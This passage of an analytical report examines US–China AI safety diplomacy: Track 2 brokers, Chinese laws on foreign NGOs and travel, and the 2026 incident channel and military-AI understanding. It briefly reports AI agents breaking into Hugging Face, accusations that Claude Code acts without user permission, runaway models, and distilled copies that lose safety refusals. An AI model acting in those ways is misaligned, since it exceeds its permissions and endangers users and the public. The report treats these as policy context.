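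Direction is the hardest of the four to judge. Xue and Zeng know what their government would dislike without being told, and they may have needed permission to appear. But a Chinese scholar may get approval for a talk and then say what he believes, while leaving out what would get him into trouble. Listeners should allow for such omissions, and Sanders could have asked about them, but they don't show that Beijing told Xue and Zeng what to say.

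The verdict on the panel would change if investigators found that a Chinese official had proposed it to Sanders's office, that a payment was tied to the speakers' appearance, that the speakers had been told what to say, or that an American organizer had secretly acted for a Chinese institution. Sanders could answer much of this by publishing who suggested the speakers and who, if anyone, paid. Brokers who arrange similar events could record this information from the start and release it with the guest list.

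## Chinese suspicion of AI safety talks and limits on foreign ties

Chinese officials and commentators worry that Washington will use AI safety to slow China down, much as critics of the Sanders panel feared that Beijing was using it to slow America down. The Chinese worry affects brokers' daily work more than the American one, because the Chinese authorities can stop a scholar's trip, a foreign grant or a conference.

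### The charge of containment

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a long version of the charge on 30 August 2026, a few weeks before Xi was due in Washington. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account often signals official thinking, although its posts are not formal policy.

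Yuyuan Tantian's *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic has caught the American disease", 2026) is mostly about Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. The article accuses the tool of monitoring users and acting without their permission, and notes that China's industry ministry had already warned of a "backdoor" in it. It also says the US government weakened its own order on frontier models, cutting the period of official access before release from 90 days to 30 and stressing that participation was voluntary.

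Any safety agreement needs a line between dangerous and acceptable AI. The writers argue that American companies have drawn that line to suit themselves and that Washington wants the rest of the world to adopt it. They say American proposals for "control" would make China "accept an order partly defined by American companies", in Bloomberg's translation. They set two conditions for substantive US-China talks: the United States must prove that its own companies face the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, and the participants must jointly separate genuine threats from ordinary technological competition.

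The second condition is sensible, and most brokers could accept it without giving anything up. The first would be a good result of negotiations but a poor condition for starting them. A government that had just made its own checks voluntary could not meet it soon, so China could use it to postpone serious talks indefinitely.

Xi had made a similar complaint in more general terms on 17 July, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the speech, which MIRI titles "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance", he said that AI must always remain under human control, but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, explains the objection to overstretching in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. She writes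 that Washington has cited national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and that Chinese officials fear it will use AI safety the same way. A broker who quotes only the sentence about human control to an American audience leaves out Xi's objection to how countries use national security.

### Amodei's essay and the Chinese reply

The Chinese critics' best evidence came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on 12 September. He called for AI developers to slow down and wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and urged the US government to keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

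Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). *China Daily* called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", as Trivium China notes. Yuyuan Tantian returned to the subject a week later, claiming that people like Amodei wanted to slow down only the countries catching up with them, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：用Anthropic等于把数据交给美国*.

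The Chinese critics are partly right. Amodei openly wants the United States to stay ahead, and a slowdown combined with chip controls would help it do so. He argues that the leading country can be careful only if its rival can't overtake it. From Beijing's perspective, he is asking China to accept second place while the United States keeps denying it the means to catch up. That doesn't mean he invented the danger, since Anthropic would have to slow down too and would be hurting itself to hold back a competitor.

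The critics also overlooked President Trump's opposition to a slowdown. He responded to calls for one by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Lee points out that this oddly put him on Beijing's side against restraint. Some influential Americans hope to combine AI safety with keeping China behind, but in September 2026 their government was not offering China any such deal.

### Chinese scholars who want talks anyway

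Wu Xinbo, who heads the international studies institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, repeated the suspicion in a milder form at the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, the week before the summit. World Journal's *中美博弈新戰場／中學者：美想藉AI對話 拖延中國發展* reports his view that Washington might be proposing an AI dialogue as another way to delay China's development, so China had to be very careful. He also said that the two countries needed to sit down and discuss the risks, and should consider writing common rules because together they have about 90% of the world's AI capability.

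Li Yan directs research on technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that foreign analysts link to the Ministry of State Security. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, she nonetheless argues that uncertainty about AI is a reason for China and the United States to talk. Nobody knows how far large language models can go or what form the risks will take, she says, and a serious accident would harm everyone. She suggests that the two countries notify each other of major AI incidents and work through extreme scenarios together. She also warns against using technical and safety standards as weapons between rival camps.

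After the summit, Li repeated Xi's objection in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, an article that welcomed the new dialogue. She wrote that responsible countries must not stretch the idea of national security to block AI supply chains. She also described a prisoner's dilemma in which the louder the calls to brake, the faster everyone accelerates. Many Western safety researchers describe the AI race in similar terms.

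At Tsinghua's security centre, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian argue that cooperation doesn't have to wait for trust. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun says that a warning system for AI incidents requires only that both countries recognize shared vulnerabilities. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls for practical cooperation alongside competition. Both take part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, so they were unlikely to call such talks a trap. Xue Lan, one of Sanders's guests, discussed China's own responsibility for AI governance in a July interview with *People's Daily*, the Party newspaper. Pekingnology introduced the interview to English readers.

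Few of these scholars dispute that the United States wants to hold China back. They disagree about how China should respond, but even Wu thinks it should talk. Their support for talks is more useful to a broker than agreement about American motives would be, because a Chinese guest can attend a meeting without first deciding that Washington means well.

### Safety groups that support export controls

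Some of the best-known figures and organizations in Western AI safety have supported chip controls, which makes the suspicion harder to answer. In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, a 2024 article in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, blames effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety.

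The magazine's case rests on the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank with funding from Open Philanthropy, the largest donor associated with the movement. Senior White House officials who were well placed to shape the controls had worked at CSET and had written and spoken about using export rules to hamper Chinese AI. Jacobin concludes from this that the controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET.

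The article shows that people with these views moved from a think tank into government, which is how think tanks in Washington usually have influence, so "directed" is too strong. The government also had its own reasons for the controls. It justified them by citing the military uses of advanced chips, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said publicly weeks earlier that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

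Supporters of the controls can also argue, as Amodei does, that a lead gives time for caution. The movement has also funded both sides of the question. Open Philanthropy has funded the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Kimmel researched how to make official talks succeed and Brian Tse of Concordia AI was once an affiliate.

That defence creates a problem for brokers, however. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, created CSET and will probably fund more work on AI between the United States and China. If it funds a dialogue, a Chinese official who looks up the donor could find that it also created a think tank known for its work on chip controls. A broker with such a grant would do well to disclose it before the official finds out, and to show that the donor doesn't choose the guests or the agenda.

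Hostile writers take the connection much further. *起底Anthropic（一）*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, portrays Anthropic as an "ideological monster" and its lobbying for chip controls as part of a plan for American dominance. Its main evidence includes a flow chart for taking over the world that an early figure in effective altruism drew in 2011, though the article concedes that the movement later cut him off. But it also quotes genuine statements by Amodei, including that chip controls may decide whether the world has one leading power or two.

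Recent events have given Chinese officials other reasons for concern. Anthropic denies its services to Chinese-controlled companies, and Bloomberg reports that officials worry the United States could use its Mythos model as a weapon against China. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Yuyuan Tantian also searched Anthropic's job advertisements. For two of three threat intelligence posts, Anthropic preferred candidates who spoke Mandarin or Russian, had worked in government or military intelligence and held a top-level security clearance. Such hiring is natural for a company that fears foreign hackers, but a Chinese official may see it differently. Four days before Amodei's essay, three American security agencies had accused six Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

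Even ambitious safety proposals from outside government can increase suspicion. Kimmel discusses Plan A, a scenario in which the two countries declare their computing power and agree to pause AI training by 2029. He thinks China may see this as a covert way to contain it. He compares this attitude to China's nuclear policy, since Beijing appears to be building towards parity and does not want to negotiate limits while it is behind.

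Chip controls have strained the official talks from the beginning. The Diplomat (2024) reported that early statements suggested Chinese officials had voiced frustration about the controls at the Geneva talks of May 2024. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China at Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave American requests to discuss AI safety "the cold shoulder", partly because of the controls. It agreed to talk, without either side having to settle the chip dispute first, after seeing little downside and noticing that other countries expected the two powers to lead.

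### What Chinese readers make of Western safety writing

AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) found that the Chinese state neither blocked Western writing on AI safety nor attacked it systematically. One would expect it to do so if it regarded AI safety mainly as an American weapon. A research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four recent essays: Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", the "Superintelligence Strategy" that Dan Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the scenario "AI 2027", and Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology".

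All four essays appeared to be freely accessible on the mainland. About 85% of the Chinese sources took no position on the essay they described, and many treated it with sympathy. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, called Amodei "gentle and elegant". "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay probably each reached more than a million readers in all, and a state media outlet covered both. The researcher concluded that no coherent official narrative about transformative AI existed, which left room for Western ideas. (Oliver Guest, who co-wrote much of the advice on dialogues cited earlier, supervised the study and suggested it.)

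But many of those readers saw edited versions. Rivalry between the United States and China is central to all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it, and only 18% of those covering Amodei's essay did. A financial news service translated nearly all of his text but dropped the paragraph that names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The researcher thinks writers and editors mostly made these cuts without being ordered to. Some of the sympathy for Amodei may therefore have depended on leaving out the passages that would offend Chinese readers most.

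In September those views were highly visible, and the tone among Chinese AI researchers changed. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Online comments were overwhelmingly supportive, and several prominent outlets covered the post sympathetically. This is worrying for brokers because researchers like Liu have closer contact with American AI developers than any other Chinese group.

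But Liu also wrote that AI might match his specialist work within a year, and that he kept working on it because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped. Many engineers in San Francisco would say the same. He seems to share much of the worry about a race while despising one of the people best known for expressing it. A broker dealing with such researchers will probably do better to bring a test and its results than an essay by the head of an American company.

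State media can also change their tone quickly. On 1 October, a week after Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue, Yuyuan Tantian, the account that had called Anthropic diseased, wrote warmly about the people who bring the two countries together. Its article *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), on picking the "low-hanging fruit" of cooperation, draws on interviews with Xiao Qian, a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and several go-between organizations. It explains that experts can reach agreement in Track 2 talks and then pass it on to policymakers.

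They still called the Western AI safety community elitist and centred on the West, with far too few Chinese participants and little interest in poorer countries, even though its discussions of governance always turn to China. They also argued that rules written without China would be hard to apply worldwide. Brokers can help with the lack of Chinese participants by inviting more Chinese researchers, but they can't change Washington's motives. And the account's view of safety talks had improved within five weeks, just after China's leaders endorsed a dialogue, so it could worsen as quickly if the official talks went badly.

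### What the law requires of a foreign broker

Foreign brokers also need legal permission to work in mainland China, even when political conditions are favorable. The Overseas NGO law explicitly covers foreign foundations, associations and think tanks. It puts the police in charge of these groups, whereas the civil affairs authorities register Chinese charities.

The law allows a foreign non-profit to operate in two ways. It can open a representative office if an approved Chinese body in its field agrees to supervise it and the police register it. By 31 December, the office must send its supervisor a plan for the coming year, including its planned spending. Alternatively, the non-profit can run a temporary activity of up to one year with a Chinese partner. The partner must be a state body, a public institution such as a university, or a recognized social organization, so a private company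 doesn't qualify.

For a two-day workshop in Shanghai, an American non-profit would normally choose the temporary route. Its partner obtains any approvals that Chinese rules require, and money to be spent in China passes through the partner's bank account. At least 15 days before the workshop, the partner gives the police the written agreement, the purpose, place and dates, and proof of where the money comes from. Western participants can therefore assume that the police know who is paying.

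The same barrier applies to grants. Chinese organizations and individuals may not accept funding from a foreign non-profit that has neither registered an office nor filed its activity. Article 53 of the law exempts foreign universities and research bodies in natural science and engineering when they cooperate with Chinese counterparts, which follow other state rules. A joint machine-learning project between Berkeley and Tsinghua may qualify, but a policy workshop organized by a think tank probably would not. This gives brokers a practical reason to describe their work as technical research, in addition to the diplomatic reasons for starting with technical questions.

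The counter-espionage law is harder to plan around because it is vaguer. The 2023 amendments extended it beyond state secrets and intelligence to "other documents, data, materials, and items" related to national security and interests, which the law doesn't define. It can apply to foreign organizations with no connection to a spy agency. A violation still requires someone to steal, pry into, buy or unlawfully supply the material, so discussing published papers should be safe. Asking what an unreleased Chinese model can do is riskier, and Guest and Williams already advise against it.

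State security has shown that it will investigate intermediaries. In May 2023 Chinese state television reported raids on Capvision, a consultancy that arranged paid interviews between Chinese specialists and its clients, and said that foreign clients had used such interviews to obtain secrets. Capvision had no role in AI safety, but a broker that pays Chinese experts for private briefings does something similar enough that a cautious expert may refuse. More recently, on the day Amodei's essay appeared, a top Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to The Korea Times. Officials who handle scholars' files may well share that view.

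### Permission to travel

Scholars at Chinese public universities generally need their institution's approval to go abroad for work, even though party and government guidance from 2016 exempted academic trips from the limits on officials' travel. People whose jobs give them access to state secrets need separate permission. The counter-espionage law allows the state security ministry to bar citizens from leaving for a period if it thinks they may endanger national security or seriously damage national interests once abroad.

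In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told the country's leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information about Chinese progress, or that Washington might have an executive arrested to use as a bargaining chip, as they believed had happened to Meng Wanzhou of Huawei in Canada. The newspaper described this as guidance, not a formal ban. It would affect a company's chief scientist more than a professor of public policy, so Chinese guests at American meetings may know AI regulation well but have no experience of training frontier models.

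The founders of the AI start-up Manus could not leave China while regulators reviewed its sale to Meta, even though the company, which began in China, had moved its headquarters to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it. The dispute was about losing technology to an American company, not about safety research, but a Chinese researcher thinking of joining a foreign safety institute could reasonably take it as a warning.

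No AI safety meeting is publicly known to have been cancelled or moved because of these laws or restrictions. This is weak evidence that none has been, because organizers who hope to return to China have little reason to announce such a problem. Refusals are also hard to count, because a scholar who expects one may just tell the organizers she is busy.

### How brokers adapt and what it costs them

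Brokers have mostly adapted by working with Chinese institutions. A local host such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted IDAIS in 2024, can satisfy the legal requirement for a partner and reassure officials. But such a host raises doubts in the West about who controls the meeting. The academy is also on the American Entity List, which gives Western companies' lawyers another reason to object.

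Concordia AI's forum and CnAISDA's 2026 workshop both coincided with the World AI Conference in Shanghai, so Chinese speakers didn't need permission to go abroad. But foreign guests add prestige to the conference, which the Chinese government uses to promote its own plans. For example, a guest who came in July 2026 to discuss loss of control over AI may appear in a report about Xi's speech.

Official vocabulary helps a Chinese partner justify the work, because an official can approve a project on keeping AI "under human control" by quoting Xi. Brokers also have to fit their concerns into official categories. Yuyuan Tantian notes that China's cybersecurity standards committee sorts AI risks into three classes, which are those inherent in the technology, those from its use and those that follow indirectly from its use, while a list from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has seven. In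 its view, the Americans tend to use "major risk" to mean catastrophe, while the Chinese tend to use it to mean harm from everyday use.

Borrowed phrases may therefore hide a disagreement. Kimmel warns that when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, Xi may mean protecting China's own technology from foreign threats, while an American reader may think he means protecting users. As an example of wording that caused trouble later, Kimmel cites a 2015 promise by the two governments not to support the theft of trade secrets with the "intent" of helping their companies. Neither government trusted the other to judge intent. Brokers can reduce this problem by explaining official terms whenever they use them, though Chinese officials may welcome the explanations less than the terms themselves.

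Some brokers, such as IDAIS, mostly avoid military subjects, which carry the greatest legal and political risk in China. American critics can object that this leaves out what worries Washington most, the Chinese military's use of AI. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue does discuss it, but a former vice foreign minister leads its Chinese team. A young non-profit without a Chinese partner of that rank would be unwise to take up the subject.

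Meeting in a third country avoids the Overseas NGO law, which applies to activities on the mainland, and a broker based in Singapore can keep its accounts and foreign staff out of reach of the Chinese police. Suspicious Americans may ask whether such an office is independent or just a Beijing organization using a more acceptable address. These arrangements also help Chinese participants less, because they still need permission to travel and are back under Chinese authority when they return.

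## The official US–China AI dialogue of 2026 and what the brokers contributed

The US and Chinese governments held no formal talks on AI risks between the Geneva meeting of May 2024 and the autumn of 2026, so brokers had little competition. Officials returned to the subject in September 2026, during trade negotiations. That setting explains much of what they agreed but makes the brokers' influence harder to see.

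### From Beijing to Washington

An official AI dialogue came up when Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but the governments did not formalize it then, according to Lim and Kok. The visit produced firmer results on trade. China agreed to buy Boeing jets and American farm goods in exchange for lower tariffs, according to KBC's *US and China discuss AI safety plan ahead of Trump-Xi summit*. Shortly before the next summit, Kimmel still found few details of the promised AI talks.

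On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs Chinese economic policy, at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, but did not explain how it would work. He argued that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency" (Business Standard, *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the talks left out export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

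The Chinese accounts were shorter. In China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), Xinhua, the state news agency, called the consultations candid and constructive. On 24 September a commerce ministry spokesman said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). He either left out the Geneva meeting or meant only the first dialogue under that mechanism.

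On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) calls the summit "short on breakthroughs" and lists its other results, including Chinese purchases of at least 10 million metric tons of American coal, lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and two pandas for an American zoo.

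The dialogue's name is itself a translation problem. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But Xinhua was still writing about AI in November. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. By the administration's definition, the statement against building superintelligence that Zeng Yi and Xue Lan supported would be a call to ban AI.

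### The exchange due by November

Bessent gave the clearest account of the agenda in a 10 November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which also runs a Track 2 dialogue. He said the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

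When the leaders met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific economic summit in Shenzhen, the incident channel still wasn't finished. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that day that officials would settle its details in the following days. Two days earlier, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) had noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

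Shenzhen produced a broader understanding about military AI, at least on the American account. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This second promise is narrower because it covers only large operations, whereas the first would also cover a drone's choice of a single target.

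VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the ministry did not mention limits on military systems. The military understanding is so far known only from one American official's account of a private conversation. That account is weaker evidence of a commitment than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which both governments put in writing.

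Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed the working-level exchange for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade mechanism, but did not say who confirmed the date. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and no result is known. The Shenzhen summit itself might count as an exchange by November, but a discussion of positions between the two presidents is a poor substitute for specialists comparing tests.

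A different working group, on agriculture, shows what a routine dialogue can look like. American and Chinese officials met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry published an account the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. They announced no agreement either, but outsiders at least know that they met, what they discussed and that they intend to continue.

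### Comparing the brokers' texts with the official agenda

Nearly everything on the official agenda had appeared earlier in unofficial dialogues or statements.

| Subject | Unofficial work | Official position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | IDAIS, Venice, 2024: incident reporting and contingency plans | Channel agreed; details not public |
| Loss of control | IDAIS, from 2023 | Both governments endorse human control; no joint measures announced |
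| Cyber and biological misuse | IDAIS, Beijing, 2024, and London, 2026 | No specific agreement announced |
| Testing | Brookings–Tsinghua, 2020, for weapons; IDAIS, Venice, 2024, for frontier models | Bessent expects an exchange of good practice |
| Military decisions | Brookings–Tsinghua, 2020 | Understanding reported by Bessent |

Brokers discuss so many subjects that some are bound to match whatever governments choose, so discussing a subject before governments do is weak evidence of influence. The case that brokers had influence is also stronger for some subjects than for others.

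The case that the brokers contributed is strongest for military decisions. By 2020 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight, six years before Bessent reported the same principle. As with the 2024 nuclear statement, the teams' main contribution would have been to persuade Beijing. But China's account of Shenzhen mentions no limits on military systems, so it is uncertain whether anyone persuaded Beijing of anything new.

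The July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face explains the American proposal for incident notification better than the brokers' work does. About 700 OpenAI agents broke into the platform, and officials could see without a Track 2 paper that a similar attack could cross a border. The IDAIS scientists had asked for incident reporting two years earlier, and Li Yan has proposed something similar between the two countries. However, the scientists wanted safety authorities in many countries to set up regular reporting, whereas the American proposal is for urgent warnings between two rivals. It looks more like a military hotline, an idea familiar to governments since the Cold War.

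The trade calendar helps explain the timing. A tariff truce was due to expire on 10 November, and the same officials were preparing tariff cuts and a summit. An incident channel was attractive to add because neither government had to give up chips or slow down a laboratory. If the summit had been about AI alone, a channel without published rules would have looked like a minor result.

The brokers and the governments use similar words about loss of control, but the Chinese government had its own source for them. In 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting, Xue's official expert committee called for AI always to remain under human control. IDAIS therefore didn't introduce the idea to Chinese leaders, though it may have helped keep their attention on it. The IDAIS scientists also asked for much more, including registration, audits and shutdown of dangerous systems. In Shenzhen, Trump said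 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, so Washington would presumably reject most of these measures.

The brokers are still more specific about misuse than the governments. IDAIS has named particular dangers, while Bessent and Xi, in their reported remarks, speak of risks and incidents in general. Biological weapons would be a natural next subject for the official dialogue, but the governments have not announced plans to discuss them.

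The agendas match most closely on testing. Venice was largely about checking models before developers release them, and Bessent's phrase about testing before release could have come from there or, equally, from his own government, which already had a testing centre and a voluntary scheme for early access to new models. Chinese regulators also test chatbots before launch. Two governments that do similar work may decide to compare methods without anyone suggesting it to them.

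Participants have made modest claims so far. Kahl's claim concerned the earlier nuclear statement, and Kelly and Beall claim to have done preparatory work in China before the Beijing summit. No broker is publicly known to have claimed credit for the notification proposal. The July attack and the summit timetable explain the proposal well enough without the brokers, though the brokers may have made the subject familiar to both delegations. This assessment could change quickly if a Treasury official remembered reading a particular Track 2 paper.

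### What former negotiators thought feasible

Kimmel's poll measures how far brokers' expectations differ from those of people who have negotiated with China. He compared the answers of people who had taken part in official dialogues under Obama, Trump and Biden with those of people active in Track 2 work on AI safety.

Each person rated twelve possible subjects from 1 to 5 for both feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress, given all the ways such talks fail. Value meant the subject's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Separate ratings were sensible because a negotiator can think a subject is vital and still expect talks on it to achieve little.

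The groups differed mainly on feasibility. The veterans gave better than even odds only to nuclear risk and repairs to open-source software, while the Track 2 group was more optimistic and also considered the subjects more urgent. Nuclear risk had a precedent from 2024, when the governments focused on one or two discrete areas rather than AI as a whole. A joint statement of principles might help the software work, but Kimmel notes that this work also requires close cooperation.

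Once Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four subjects led:

- AI that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- dangers from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

Open-source software is missing from this list, although the veterans thought it feasible. Presumably its value scores were lower, or the Track 2 group liked it less. Kimmel thinks the first three subjects did well because experts can discuss them technically and because neither government wants terrorists to obtain a new pathogen. Edelman's remarks about the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue are consistent with this explanation.

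An incident channel isn't in the panel's top four either, yet it was the first thing the governments announced. This doesn't prove the panel wrong, because announcing a channel is much easier than getting someone to answer it. The nuclear forecast has fared a little better. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that China, Russia and the United States declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war must never be fought and agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks. But the newspaper added that three-way arms negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal was so much smaller.

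The poll can't show who is right about the rest, and its five-point scale converts only roughly into odds. Veterans of the failed talks may have learned something general about China, or they may have learned about cyber theft and trade, where interests conflict more sharply. The Track 2 participants know the AI risks better, but agreeable unofficial meetings are poor preparation for a negotiation that requires concessions. I'd trust the Track 2 participants more to judge which promises are worth having, but the veterans more to judge whether officials will keep them.

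### Why earlier channels failed

Kimmel describes three ways in which channels between Washington and Beijing have failed. Some ended during political crises, such as Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, the NATO bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, and the collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese jet. Others went unused, like the crisis line during the balloon incident. And some agreements were impossible to enforce, such as the 2015 promise on commercial cyber theft.

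The new AI channel is vulnerable to all three. Its place inside the trade mechanism gives it regular meetings and senior sponsors, but it may not survive a tariff war. The Chinese military would not take a call about a balloon, and a ministry might likewise hesitate to take one about a model that had attacked a power grid, especially before it knew whose model it was. "Serious incident" could also be as hard to define as "intent" was in 2015.

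Lim and Kok quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who thinks such a mechanism is easily achievable but wonders whether anyone will use it effectively. He also notes that private companies are not part of it so far. That is a serious weakness, because a company would usually know about a runaway model before any official did. The mechanism would then depend on the company telling its government promptly, and on that government deciding to tell a rival.

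### The distillation accusations

Relations between the two countries' developers were already poor when the September talks began. On 8 September the National Security Agency and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. This can transfer much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the original cost.

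Developers also routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The complaint was about distilling somebody else's model without permission. The agencies added that the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than acting on Beijing's orders. China called the accusation groundless.

Distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. A copied model may have the original's skills in biology or hacking without its refusals, because whoever copies it chooses which answers to train on. Distillation also weakens an argument for American restraint. If Chinese developers can copy an American model soon after its release, a slowdown in the United States might slow them down too, but American companies would get less of a lead from their spending.

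The accusation makes discussions of testing more delicate for brokers. American companies will be reluctant to explain how they detect a dangerous answer if the listener's employer may have been collecting their models' answers in bulk. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects sensitive subjects such as distillation to come up at later official meetings, after the two sides have built some trust. He may be right about the order, but the accusation is one reason trust will take time to build.

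### Is talking worth it?

Bessent met He twelve days later despite the dispute. Bessent argued for talks partly because even a rival's answers can provide useful information. When a Chinese official explains what his government tests before release, Washington learns what Beijing fears and perhaps what it has overlooked. Schneider's war games gave the Brookings–Tsinghua teams similar information. Talks may also prevent officials from mistaking an accident for an attack.

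Kimmel favours talks but sets out the hawks' objections fairly. Slow negotiations preserve the status quo, which may suit China. Both governments may also want to talk without acting, because talks give them something to put in a communiqué and make them look responsible. Kimmel replies that export controls already have an economic channel and should stay there. He thinks the two governments will never agree on censorship. But he argues that a dispute over chips is no reason to ignore risks that hurt both countries.

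The talks had not won China a pause in US export controls by November. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including Chinese access to them through rented data centres abroad. Michelle Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved at the summit. The talks were also not obviously holding back American safety rules, since Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails.

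The same events give Chinese sceptics reason to complain. Bessent was negotiating safeguards with China while telling Americans that their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Cui Fan, a Beijing economist, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, which is a fair description of what Bessent said. Talks can work on that basis as long as they are limited to accidents and terrorism, where China can cooperate without accepting a US lead.

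The risk of leakage is real but depends on the subject, as Guest and Williams noted about unofficial meetings. Officials can exchange the names of duty officers without risk, but a detailed account of how an evaluation failed might help the other country's engineers. The risk is not a good reason to avoid talking altogether.

The most serious objection in this case is that the dialogue gives false reassurance. Politicians can now say that the two countries have an incident channel and have agreed on human control of military AI, but the public doesn't know whether the channel works or what the agreement means. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely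 on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must stay with people. Commanders could then approve every strike while having little real control.

### What brokers can do now

Brokers are well prepared to work on that definition. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams already have their glossary, the Chinese proposal for grading weapons by automation, and Sun Chenghao's warning about human approval that is only a formality. Officials who want to turn Bessent's sentence into a rule could start with these materials, even if they didn't need the brokers to come up with the sentence.

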